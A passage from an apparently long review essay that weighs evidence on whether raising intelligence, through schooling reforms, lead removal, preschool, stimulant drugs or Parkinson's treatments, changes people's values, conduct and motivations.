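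$$\text{effect of one IQ point on values} = \frac{\text{effect of the reform on values}}{\text{effect of the reform on IQ}}$$

This is valid only if the reform changed values solely by raising intelligence. That is much harder to believe, because longer schooling also affects people's friends and wages.

### School reforms and crime

Sweden introduced a similar reform between 1949 and 1962, one municipality at a time. It raised compulsory schooling from seven or eight years to nine and stopped sending academic pupils to separate schools. In *Cognitive and emotional outcomes after prolonged education* (2017), Lager, Seblova and colleagues studied the army test scores of 320,182 men. Those who had attended the new schools had about half a year more schooling and scored 0.75 IQ points higher.

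The reform also reduced crime. Randi Hjalmarsson, Helena Holmlund and Matthew Lindquist estimated in 2015 that each extra year of schooling from the reform cut a man's chance of being convicted of a crime by 6.7% and of going to prison by 15.5%. They found no clear effect on women. Economists have reported similar falls in crime after the United States and Britain made pupils stay in school longer.

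Higher intelligence probably explains only a small part of the fall in convictions. The army scores imply a gain of about 1.5 IQ points, or 0.1 SD, per extra year of schooling. For that gain to explain the whole fall, a full SD of intelligence would have to cut a man's chance of conviction by about half. The correlation of -0.13 between intelligence and antisocial personality disorder suggests a cut of perhaps 15 to 25%, even if the whole correlation is causal. Better pay may also have reduced crime. *Does Education Foster Civic-Minded Citizens?* (Almén, Elinder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that the reform raised average earnings at around age 40 by 1.4%, although many pupils got no extra schooling from it.

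There is no good evidence that the reform made people more mentally stable. The army psychologists who interviewed conscripts also rated how calmly each man handled stress, and men from the new schools scored 0.03 SD lower on this "emotional control". Lager and colleagues suggest that the extra year of school replaced a year of work for many boys, and that work may have taught them more self-control. But when the researchers kept only the municipalities with scores from both before and after the reform, the fall almost disappeared, while most of the IQ gain remained. Similarly, when Britain raised its school-leaving age, intelligence scores rose, but *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income* found little evidence of any effect on well-being.

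### A school meant to produce better citizens

After the Second World War, many European governments hoped that better schools would make people more democratic. Sweden replaced a curriculum that stressed duty, patriotism and Christian ethics with one that stressed critical thinking, democracy and solidarity with people beyond one's family and country. The new curriculum also added social science as a subject.

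Almén and colleagues tested whether this worked, using official records for 1.26 million people born between 1943 and 1954. The records covered voting in seven elections, blood donations between the ages of 57 and 62, and charitable gifts of at least 200 kronor. People with more schooling did more of all three. The chance of giving to charity was 3.5 percentage points higher for each extra year of schooling.

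The reform lengthened the average person's schooling by about 0.28 years. If schooling were the whole cause of its association with each behaviour, the reform's expected effect on that behaviour would be about 0.28 times the association.

| Behaviour | Average | Expected effect (percentage points) | Measured effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of elections voted in | 80.3% | +0.7 | +0.07 |
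| Gave blood | 4.7% | +0.06 | -0.12 |
| Gave to charity | 32.7% | +1.0 | -0.54 |

Only the fall in giving is clearly larger than chance would produce. The voting data rule out an effect larger than about a third of the expected size.

One explanation is that people who stay in school longer were already more likely to vote and give. Another is that the extra schooling helped but the new curriculum or the mixed classes did harm. Pupils with educated fathers offer a partial test, because they got the new kind of school but little extra time in it. Their charitable giving fell by 0.9 percentage points, which fits the second explanation, but their voting and blood donation did not fall, which doesn't. A change in intelligence probably didn't cause the fall in giving, because the reform had no clear effect on the test scores of boys from professional families.

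The Swedish result is strong evidence that this school didn't make people more public-spirited, but weak evidence about intelligence, because the gain was only 0.75 IQ points, or 0.05 SD. The twin comparison by Elinder and Erixson suggests that intelligence raises giving and voting by about 5 percentage points per SD. At that rate, the gain should have raised each by roughly 0.2 percentage points. Even a study of more than a million people can barely detect an effect that small, and a slightly worse curriculum could easily cancel it out.

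Almén and colleagues also used surveys to study reforms in 11 other European countries. They found no significant effect on voting or charitable giving. Blood donation rose by 7 percentage points overall, but not in the countries where the reforms had clearly lengthened schooling. An earlier, fairly small study of Norway's reform also found no significant effect on voting.

Extra schooling may change what people say they value more than what they do. Almén and colleagues describe research in which people who stayed in school longer because of these reforms were less hostile to immigration. Earlier work on the Swedish reform found that it made people from disadvantaged backgrounds more likely to run for political office. They may have become more ambitious, but they may equally have gained the confidence and knowledge of politics that richer candidates already had.

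### Lead

Lead is chemically similar to calcium, so it can enter the brain and disrupt the signals between nerve cells that calcium normally controls. Young children, whose brains are still developing, absorb more of it than adults do. For most of the twentieth century, much of the lead in the air came from petrol.

The Dunedin study in New Zealand measured the lead in 579 children's blood at age 11. The average was 11 micrograms per decilitre, more than twice the level that now calls for medical attention. Each additional 5 micrograms per decilitre was associated with an IQ about 1.6 points lower at age 38. Exposure in Dunedin was unrelated to social class, which makes the effects of lead easier to separate from those of poverty than in most countries, where poor children are exposed to more lead.

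Reuben, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits*, asked people who knew the participants well to describe the participants' adult personalities. For each additional 5 micrograms of lead, participants were 0.14 SD less conscientious, 0.09 SD less agreeable and 0.10 SD more neurotic. They also had slightly more symptoms of mental illness, including symptoms of psychosis and mania. These figures allow for social class, the mother's IQ and mental illness in the family.

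Lower intelligence can't be the main reason for the change in personality. A loss of 1.6 IQ points is only 0.11 SD. For that to make someone 0.14 SD less conscientious, each SD of intelligence would have to raise conscientiousness by about 1.3 SD, and no personality trait is anywhere near that closely tied to intelligence. More likely, lead harms several brain functions separately. *What are the effects of early childhood exposure to environmental lead* (Fraas et al., 2025) cites research in which lead weakened people's ability to hold back an impulse but not their ability to switch between ways of thinking.

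A much larger study, *Impact of childhood lead exposure* (Schwaba et al., 2021), linked old records of lead in the air in 269 American counties and 37 European nations to personality questionnaires from over 1.5 million people. Americans from counties with more lead were less agreeable and less conscientious, and the younger ones were more neurotic. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to the removal of lead from petrol. People born after lead levels had begun to fall in their county were more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than people born there earlier.

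They were also younger, and had grown up with different schools, technology and family life. Schwaba et al. acknowledged that differences between generations might explain the result. Fraas et al., whose team included two of the original researchers, tested this by adjusting separately for each year of birth. In effect, they compared people of the same age from counties where lead levels peaked at different times. The estimated effects on personality shrank almost to zero, and the estimates were precise.

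The same team had earlier reached a different result with other data, so the matter isn't settled. *Effects of Early Childhood Exposure to Ambient Lead and Particulate Matter* (2023) combined estimates of lead from vehicle exhausts between 1969 and 1981 with questionnaires from 130,000 adults. Even after adjusting for differences between generations, the team found that more lead in the first five years of life made people less agreeable. It also made them more open to new experiences, which is hard to call damage. The Dunedin results are perhaps more reliable, since they come from blood tests of individual children, but 579 people is a small sample for effects of this size.

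Reuben and colleagues report that most studies measuring children's lead exposure find more antisocial and criminal behaviour among those with higher exposure. In a group from Cincinnati, those with more lead in childhood also scored higher on psychopathic traits as young adults. In Dunedin, children with more lead were more antisocial at 11, but the link between lead and adult conduct problems and addiction was weak enough to be due to chance. Some writers have probably exaggerated in crediting the removal of lead with most of the fall in American crime since the early 1990s. Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro pooled the research in 2022 and estimated that lead explains 7 to 28% of the fall in homicide. They also found signs that journals had favoured studies with larger effects.

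If removing lead did make people kinder or more law-abiding, it did so by preventing brain damage. Making people with healthy brains more intelligent may have quite different effects.

### The Perry Preschool

In the 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, divided 123 poor Black children with low IQ scores into two groups, mostly at random. One group of 58 went to the Perry Preschool on weekday mornings, usually for two years from age three, and teachers visited their homes every week. The other 65 had no preschool.

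At five, the children who had attended preschool had an average IQ of about 95, some 12 points higher than the others. By ten, both groups averaged about 85. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob note that such fade-out is common in preschool programmes. Yet by the age of 40, 36% of the preschool group had been arrested five or more times, compared with 55% of the others.

The children had higher IQ scores than their peers at five, but they were no longer any more intelligent when they reached the age at which people start committing serious crimes. Their fewer arrests by 40 therefore don't show that higher intelligence reduced crime. James Heckman and colleagues later traced a good part of the fall in crime to less aggressive and disruptive behaviour at primary school. The programme had taught children to plan their activities and settle disputes with one another, and its teachers had worked with their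 parents.

The temporary gain may still have helped, if children who started school with higher scores got on better with their teachers and kept the good habits that followed. The sample is also too small to show exactly how much crime fell. But Perry is good evidence that conduct can improve without a lasting rise in intelligence, so when both improve together, intelligence may not be the cause.

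### The twentieth-century rise in test scores

In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn showed that average IQ scores had been rising in many countries, often by about three points a decade, a trend now called the Flynn effect. More schooling is one cause. Brinch and Galloway estimate that scores rose by about 1.6 points between Norwegian men born in 1950 and those born in 1958, and that a reform that lengthened schooling accounts for over a third of the increase. Better nutrition, less childhood disease and smaller families may also have contributed.

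Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that this rise helped make people more moral. The largest gains were on tests of abstract reasoning, which lets people set aside their own position and ask how a rule would look to those on the other side of it. Flynn gave the example of asking his father to imagine waking up with black skin. His father dismissed the question because nobody had ever turned black overnight, so he couldn't learn anything from it about racism.

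Intelligence could plausibly change values this way, and the idea fits the decline of open racism and the spread of rights for women and minorities. But the trend can't show that it happened, because wealth, schooling, television and life expectancy all rose over the same period, and any two things that rise together will be correlated, whatever the cause. The timing doesn't fit very well either, since the American homicide rate roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980 while IQ scores kept rising. Pinker blames that increase on other social changes, and he may be right, but other social changes could just as well explain the improvements.

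It is also uncertain how much general intelligence rose. In many countries, scores on vocabulary and arithmetic tests increased much less than scores on abstract puzzles, which suggests that people may have become more familiar with certain kinds of problem. If so, a population could become better at imagining other people's positions without becoming much more intelligent overall.

A rise in intelligence that everyone shares also differs from a rise for a few. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* covers a German vocabulary test on which average scores went up but the spread of scores stayed about the same. Someone who is more intelligent than their neighbours tends to get a better job and more status, which may affect how they treat people. Nobody gains that advantage if everyone's score rises by ten points, but a small group of enhanced people would have a very large one.

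## Stimulant drugs in healthy people

In a drug trial, researchers can give someone a capsule, test them an hour or two later, and test the same person on a placebo a week afterwards, whereas school reforms and cleaner air changed many things at once over many years. Most trials in healthy people have used the stimulants methylphenidate (Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Doctors prescribe the first two mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep during the day. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, cite a survey in which about 2% of American adults had used prescription stimulants non-medically in the past year, most often to improve their thinking.

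### How the drugs work

Nerve cells communicate by releasing chemicals into the gaps between them, then pump much of each chemical back in. Methylphenidate blocks the pumps for dopamine and noradrenaline, so more of both stays in the gap (Sahakian, Bruhl and colleagues, 2015, *The impact of neuroscience on society*). Dextroamphetamine also makes cells release extra dopamine. Modafinil blocks the dopamine pump only weakly and affects several other brain chemicals, and nobody is sure which of these effects matters most.

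Noradrenaline helps keep people alert. Dopamine affects how much work an animal will do for a reward, according to a review by Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues (2026), *Neurochemical drivers of effort*. In a typical experiment, a rat can either press a lever many times for a food it likes or eat ordinary chow without working. When researchers block the rat's dopamine, it presses less and eats more chow, although it still likes the better food as much as before. Methylphenidate and modafinil make the rat willing to work again.

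Being more willing to work can raise a person's test score without making them more able. Someone who usually gives up on a puzzle after two minutes may solve it in five if it seems worth the trouble, but the extra time won't help if they can't see how the puzzle works. Brain scans suggest that stimulants mostly affect willingness. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) linked the drugs to changes in the brain systems for wakefulness and reward, but not in those that direct attention. The drugs also reversed the effects of too little sleep on behaviour and the brain.

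### Effects on test scores

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of single doses in people who weren't short of sleep.

| Drug | Studies | Average gain (SD) | Abilities that clearly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | Recall, sustained attention, holding back a response |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating what is held in memory |
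| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (could be chance) | None |

The analysis covered memory, attention and mental control, but not abstract reasoning, one of the best single indicators of general intelligence. If the gain of 0.21 SD were in general intelligence, it would equal about 3 IQ points for a few hours.

Dextroamphetamine's estimated effect is the same size as methylphenidate's but less certain, so Roberts and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it doesn't work and that researchers can probably stop testing it as an enhancer. All the estimates may be too high, though, because another 22 papers didn't report usable figures, and many of those had found no effect. A separate meta-analysis, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, puts modafinil's overall effect at 0.10 SD.

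Repantis and colleagues tested reasoning in 48 young men, who took a placebo on one day and a single dose of methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine on another, with 16 men for each drug. None of the drugs reliably improved reasoning, although 16 men are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The men got 74% of the reasoning problems right on methylphenidate and 68% on the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. Methylphenidate did make them feel less tired, and a day later they remembered about 21 of the 72 words they had studied, compared with 14 after the placebo. Caffeine shortened reaction times, and modafinil had no reliable effect on any measure. A more recent trial of low-dose methylphenidate in 25 people, described by PsyPost, found an improvement only in memory for numbers.

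People may believe these drugs work because of how the drugs make them feel. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, Batistela, Bueno and colleagues (2016) gave 36 men a placebo or one of three doses of the drug. The drug didn't improve any test score, but men on the two higher doses reported greater well-being than men on the placebo. With nine men in each group, the trial could have missed a real benefit. Everyone also got full marks on one of the attention tests, so that test couldn't have shown an improvement.

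Able people may also have less to gain from stimulants. Both too little and too much dopamine or noradrenaline impair thinking. Caviola and Faber (2015), in *Pills or Push-Ups?*, suggest that people who already perform well may be near the best level, so a drug can push them past it. They cite several studies in which methylphenidate worsened the performance of strong performers.

### The knapsack trial

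Most laboratory tests are simpler than the problems people want smart drugs for. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a harder test, the knapsack problem. The player gets a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and has to find the most valuable combination within a weight limit.

Suppose the bag holds 10 kg, and the items are a lamp (6 kg, $30), a radio (5 kg, $24) and a clock (5 kg, $23). An obvious rule is to keep adding whichever item gives the most value per kilogram. The lamp goes in first, at $5 per kilogram, but then nothing else fits and the contents are worth $30. The radio and the clock together weigh 10 kg and are worth $47.

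Bowman and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how many items the player has to choose correctly before the obvious rule will solve the rest. This example has a difficulty of one, because once the radio is in the bag, the lamp no longer fits and following the rule leads to the clock. The problems in the trial ranged in difficulty from zero to four. Each had 10 or 12 items, and 12 items can be combined in 4,096 ways, too many for anyone to check in the four minutes allowed.

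Forty volunteers aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. They took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo, one per session in random order, all in identical capsules. These doses are at the high end of what doctors prescribe. Ninety minutes after taking each capsule, the volunteers attempted eight knapsack problems twice each, by clicking items in and out of the knapsack on a screen that showed the total weight and value.

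Participants worked harder when they took the drugs. Methylphenidate added about 29 seconds and six moves per problem, and dextroamphetamine added about 19 seconds and seven moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could have been due to chance. After taking methylphenidate, participants spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after taking the placebo.

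The extra work didn't help. People found the best solution about half the time, with or without a drug. On the drugs, the average value of their bags fell by a statistically significant but tiny amount, apparently about 0.3% of the best possible value.

All three drugs reduced what Bowman and colleagues call the quality of effort, the average value gained per move, by as much as making a problem 1.5 points harder. People who did best on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who did worst tended to rise above it. The correlation in quality of effort between the placebo and methylphenidate was -0.43, so someone 1 SD above average on the placebo would be expected to be 0.43 SD below average on methylphenidate. The correlation was -0.55 for modafinil and -0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Standard tests of memory, planning and reaction time didn't predict whom the drugs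 would help or harm.

Bowman and colleagues think the drugs make people keener to work but less systematic. Earlier work had shown that success depends heavily on the first full bag a player packs. People on the drugs packed a first bag that shared fewer items with the best solution, then made more moves, which seemed more random. Strong performers had the most room to get worse because they had been the most systematic. Weak performers improved just by spending longer on the task.

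This explanation is plausible, but value per move is an awkward measure because checking for a better answer lowers it. Someone who fills a bag to 90% of the best possible value in 15 moves gains 6% per move. If she then makes six more moves looking for a better combination and finds none, her score drops to 4.3%, although her thinking was no worse. The poorer first bags are better evidence of muddled thinking, because later checking can't affect them.

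The reversal also needs a replication. Random error alone can't explain it, since that would push the correlations towards zero, not below it. But methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act on the brain in similar ways, and people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. This is hard to explain if both drugs disrupt the methods of strong performers. It suggests that some of the individual differences in this small trial are unreliable. If the reversal is real, these drugs would be a poor choice for an enhancement project, which would presumably recruit strong performers.

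### Willingness to work and to take risks

Stimulants raise intelligence so little, if at all, that they can't show what a large gain would do to someone's values. But a treatment meant to improve thinking could also act directly on what people want, and dopamine is an obvious route.

The best-supported change is in willingness to work. Periche-Tomas and colleagues describe research by Andrew Westbrook's team in which methylphenidate made healthy people more willing to do demanding mental tasks for a reward, by making the benefits seem larger relative to the effort. Suppose a hard task pays $2 more than an easy one, but the extra effort feels as bad as losing $2.50. Most people would choose the easy task. If a drug makes the extra $2 feel like $2.60, they will choose the hard one, even though they want the same things as before.

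In a later experiment with 100 people, *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) found that methylphenidate helped people learn by trial and error which button went with which picture, and made them less likely to learn to avoid whatever had taken more effort.

How well this has been replicated depends on the kind of effort. According to *Catecholaminergic modulation of the cost of cognitive control in healthy older adults*, many studies of animals and people show that more dopamine increases willingness to make physical effort, but the evidence on mental effort is less clear. In *A low dosage of the dopamine D2-receptor antagonist sulpiride affects effort allocation*, Ohmann, Kuper and Wacker (2020) gave 203 men either a placebo or a low dose of sulpiride, which should increase dopamine. They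 predicted that the drug would make the men work harder for rewards, but the results contradicted this.

Someone who already wanted power would pursue it harder if they had more drive. None of these experiments tested that, since the participants worked for small sums of money or for points.

The evidence on confidence and risk is thinner. Caviola and Faber cite one experiment in which modafinil made people overconfident in their judgements. Bowman and colleagues cite another in which people on methylphenidate were less put off by high stakes when deciding whether to persist with a risky choice. The effect may also vary between people. *Methylphenidate enhances or impairs the cognitive control of Pavlovian bias* reports a study of 100 people in which the drug made some better and others worse at resisting the automatic pull of cues they had learned to link with reward or punishment, depending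 on their working memory. An overconfident researcher working longer hours could do a lot of damage, but a few small experiments can't show how likely that is.

### Harming and sharing

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) tested whether dopamine affects concern for other people. They gave 86 healthy people either a placebo or levodopa, a Parkinson's drug that the brain turns into dopamine. Another 89 people took a placebo or citalopram, a common antidepressant that raises serotonin. Everyone then made 172 choices between more money with more mildly painful electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. In some choices the person deciding would receive the shocks, and in others an anonymous stranger would. At the end, the computer picked one choice and carried it out.

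Crockett and colleagues described the choices with a model that, leaving out an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, is

$$V = (1-\kappa)m - \kappa s$$

Here *V* is how attractive an offer is, *m* is the extra money and *s* is the number of extra shocks. Someone with a *κ* of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit, while someone with a *κ* close to 1 will give up a lot of money to prevent a single shock. Each person had one *κ* for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger.

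People on the placebo were kinder to the stranger than to themselves. In the citalopram study, they wanted about 35p for each shock they received and 44p for each one the stranger received. Levodopa narrowed this kind of gap, and people who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment. The evidence for this effect is weak, because a narrowing that large would occur by chance about one time in 25, and levodopa had no significant effect on concern for the stranger alone.

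Citalopram had a stronger effect. It raised the price people put on a shock to 60p when they would receive it themselves and 73p when a stranger would. Both prices rose by a similar proportion, so the drug probably made people more averse to causing pain in general rather than more compassionate. Neither drug changed how much the shocks hurt.

People's tendency to spare the stranger appeared in both placebo groups and in an earlier study. The evidence for the drug effects is weaker, because each comes from a single experiment.

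Tolcapone, a drug that slows the breakdown of dopamine, seemed to make people fairer. *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* summarises an experiment by Ignacio Sáez and colleagues in which healthy people divided money between themselves and others. On tolcapone they gave away about the same amount overall but chose more equal divisions. This may be consistent with the levodopa result. In the levodopa experiment, people on the placebo put the stranger's comfort ahead of their own, so treating both equally meant giving the stranger more shocks. But Crockett and colleagues also cite earlier work in which levodopa made people more selfish about money, which a preference for equality wouldn't explain.

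Other results depend on who is giving and who is receiving. *Enhancement in dopamine reduces generous behaviour in women* (Oroz Artigas, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested pramipexole, which imitates dopamine. According to *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine*, women who took it shared less with people close to them but more with people they hardly knew. Amisulpride, which blocks dopamine, also made women share less with those close to them, while men shared more. These results suggest that dopamine doesn't simply make people more or less generous, since drugs that imitate it and block it should then have opposite effects. However, a small dose of a blocking drug can increase the release of dopamine, which complicates the comparison.

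Drugs that act on dopamine can probably shift moral and social choices a little, but nobody can yet predict in which direction. Most of these experiments used drugs that few people take to think better, so the results may not apply to methylphenidate or modafinil.

### Psychosis and dependence

Dopamine also seems to affect how suspicious people are. In *Dopamine manipulations modulate paranoid social inferences in healthy people*, participants judged the motives of partners who had kept all the money. Those who had taken haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug that blocks dopamine, were less inclined to think their partner had meant to harm them.

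Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, can cause psychosis, although this is rare at prescribed doses. In 2019, Lauren Moran and colleagues reported on about 222,000 Americans aged 13 to 25 who had started taking a stimulant for ADHD. Over the next few months, 0.21% of those on amphetamine developed psychosis, compared with 0.10% of those on methylphenidate. The study had no untreated group, so it shows only that amphetamine was riskier than methylphenidate. In 2024, Moran's team compared young people in hospital with a first episode of psychosis or mania with other psychiatric patients. The odds of psychosis or mania were 2.7 times as high among those who had taken prescribed amphetamine in the past month, and more than 5 times as high at large doses. Methylphenidate showed no clear increase. Doctors may have prescribed amphetamine to some of these patients because the early symptoms of their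 illness looked like ADHD, but the higher risk at larger doses suggests that the drug itself contributed.

Trials in healthy volunteers can't show how often this would happen to people who took stimulants as enhancers. Even if a single dose were as risky as those months of amphetamine treatment, researchers would need to test about 1,400 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The largest stimulant experiments described above had 100 participants. Researchers also turn away the people most at risk. Bowman and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of psychiatric illness, and Repantis and colleagues also excluded anyone with a family history of it.

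Dependence is just as hard to study in a trial that lasts an afternoon. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* (2025) describes how Sigmund Freud tested cocaine on himself and other healthy people in the 1880s. He reported more self-control, a greater capacity for work and no harmful effects. Methylphenidate and amphetamine are much safer than cocaine when people take them as prescribed, but both can be addictive. Roberts and colleagues say methylphenidate has a high potential for abuse, and warn that an overdose can cause delirium, hallucinations and paranoia. Modafinil is less likely to be abused, and researchers have studied it as a treatment for cocaine addiction. *Safety of Stimulants Across Patient Populations* (Oliva, Prudente and colleagues, 2025) found more side effects with stimulants than with placebos across 93 trials with patients, and called for longer studies of misuse.

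There is no good evidence that the benefits last after the drug wears off. In the trial by Repantis and colleagues, the men who took methylphenidate remembered more words the next day, but they had learned those words while on the drug. Roberts and colleagues could analyse only single doses and considered the gains "likely transient". The shifts in moral choice probably fade too, though Crockett and colleagues tested people only while the drug was active.

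Dependence can last long after a dose wears off, and it changes what a person wants. Many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, so their deeper values may be intact, but they can still neglect other people and take serious risks to get it. Months or years of treatment can reveal changes in motivation that a single dose can't. The longest experience with dopamine drugs comes from people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom developed desires they had never had before.

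## Parkinson's treatments that changed what patients wanted

Doctors use drugs and brain implants to help people with Parkinson's disease move, but some patients who received them began to gamble, shop or pursue sex as they never had before. Although these treatments do not make anyone more intelligent, a treatment meant to improve thinking could change motives in the same way, because the brain circuits for movement, thought and desire run close together and share some of the same chemicals.

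### Drugs that imitate dopamine

In Parkinson's disease, dopamine-producing cells die in a part of the brain that helps control movement, and patients become slow, stiff and shaky. Levodopa replaces some of the missing dopamine. Dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, imitate dopamine by acting directly on its receptors. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) explains that these receptors lie in the brain's reward pathway as well as its movement pathway. One common theory is that the disease damages the movement pathway more, so a dose large enough to get someone walking overstimulates the reward pathway.

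People with an impulse control disorder repeatedly give in to urges even though this harms them or others. In DOMINION, the largest study of these disorders in Parkinson's patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 people at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada about four kinds of behaviour. MDedge's *Dopa Therapy May Up Impulse Disorders in PD* reports the results as the team first presented them.

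| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

If the drugs caused the whole difference, they gave a disorder to about one in ten of the patients who took them. A single survey can't prove that they did. Age could explain part of the difference, because doctors often prefer agonists for younger patients, and patients aged 65 or under had more than twice the odds of a disorder. But after adjustment for age and other risk factors, the odds were still 2.8 times as high among people taking an agonist, and they were higher at larger doses. Rates were similar for patients taking pramipexole and ropinirole. Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes pramipexole, paid for the study and had no obvious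 reason to want this result.

In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, also found signs of an impulse control disorder in 15.4% of patients on agonists and 6.9% of the rest. Parkinson's disease isn't necessary for this effect, since Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases*, reported more such symptoms in people who took agonists for hormonal illnesses.

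DOMINION counted only the disorders that people had at the time. Jean-Christophe Corvol's team followed 411 French patients, most of whom took agonists at some point. About 45% had an impulse control disorder at some time during the next five years, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher than thought*.

The drugs may partly strengthen inclinations that people already have. In DOMINION, a family history of gambling problems doubled the odds of a disorder. The Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found that patients with these disorders were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill. An enhancement project could screen for such histories but would miss people whose inclinations had never shown.

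### Stopping the drug

DOMINION interviewed each patient only once, so it can't show what happens when people stop taking an agonist. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017) was able to examine this. Disorders remained common among patients who had reduced their dose, even by more than half. Patients who had stopped completely no longer had significantly higher odds of a disorder than people who had never taken an agonist. This doesn't prove that they fully recovered, because an estimate from a small group can miss a real difference.

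A European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, also found that most of these behaviours were less common in former users of agonists than in current users. Patients with bad urges have the most reason to stop, so former users should include many people who once had a disorder, which makes the lower rates more encouraging.

Doctors are fairly confident that changing the medication helps, though the evidence is thinner than their confidence suggests. *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease* says that a lower dose is usually enough, but Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, found only four earlier reports on how often the behaviours went away.

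Stopping the drug also makes the stiffness and tremor worse, so some patients may hide their urges so that they can stay on it. A researcher who owed her best work to an enhancing drug would have a similar reason to hide its side effects.

### Who notices

Doctors had prescribed the newer agonists for several years before they recognised the problem, partly because few patients mention it unless asked. *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports a Swedish survey of patients with these disorders, in which 49% had reported the problem to the clinic and only 14% said that anyone there had asked about it.

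MDedge also describes a study by the neurologist Howard Weiss, who found past or present disorders in 23 of 165 patients. Only ten of these cases were known before the study, and in 12 the crucial information came from a relative. One daughter said her father was spending large sums at the race track, though he told the doctors he had no reason to go there because he didn't gamble. Another patient, a churchgoer who disapproved of gambling, was spending $200 a week on lottery tickets, which she said drew her like a magnet.

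The churchgoer still held her old opinion of gambling, so her case looks more like a new craving than a change in what she ultimately cared about. Other patients don't think of their behaviour as a problem, according to *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, and some hide it out of shame. An observer often can't tell whether someone hasn't noticed a change, doesn't mind it or is lying about it.

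Relatives don't always notice more than patients do. An earlier Swiss study of 64 patients found that they reported fewer problems than their caregivers did. But *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (Staubo, Størset and colleagues, 2026), which gave questionnaires to 42 Scandinavian patients and their caregivers, found no consistent difference of that kind. Three patients gave answers that indicated compulsive sexual behaviour, but their caregivers' answers did not. The studies may have differed because the Scandinavian patients had been ill for less time, or because people now know more about the risk. Anyone monitoring an enhanced person should therefore ask both the person and their family, and would still miss some changes.

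### Deep brain stimulation

When drugs no longer work well enough, surgeons can implant electrodes deep in the brain, most often in a small structure called the subthalamic nucleus. A stimulator in the chest sends a steady series of weak electrical pulses through wires to the electrodes. A clinician sets the strength, length and frequency of the pulses, and the patient can switch the device on and off.

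The electrodes target a circuit that controls movement. This circuit runs alongside others involved in emotion, motivation and self-restraint, so the current may spread to them (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021, *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*).

*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses a Dutch case in which a 62-year-old man became manic and medication couldn't control it. While the device was on, his doctors did not consider him rational enough to consent to treatment. Turning it off would have brought back the symptoms it treated. A philosopher who wrote about him suggested that he might have preferred to leave it on because he felt more like himself that way.

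The case shows that the changes a stimulator causes may influence the patient's decision about whether to continue, as Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*. Drugs pose this difficulty less sharply because a dose wears off and the patient decides whether to take another, whereas a stimulator keeps running until someone turns it off.

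Most reported changes are milder, and doctors can often reverse them. *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen, 2020) summarises a study of ten patients, three with no psychiatric history, who developed psychiatric symptoms after surgery. The symptoms eased when doctors adjusted the stimulation or moved the electrode. None of the patients thought they had become a different person, though some felt the device had overridden their will. Others felt it had restored a younger, more energetic self that the disease had taken away.

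In another set of interviews, reported in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives said the patient had become more impulsive, irritable or selfish. Some of these changes faded within months and others lasted.

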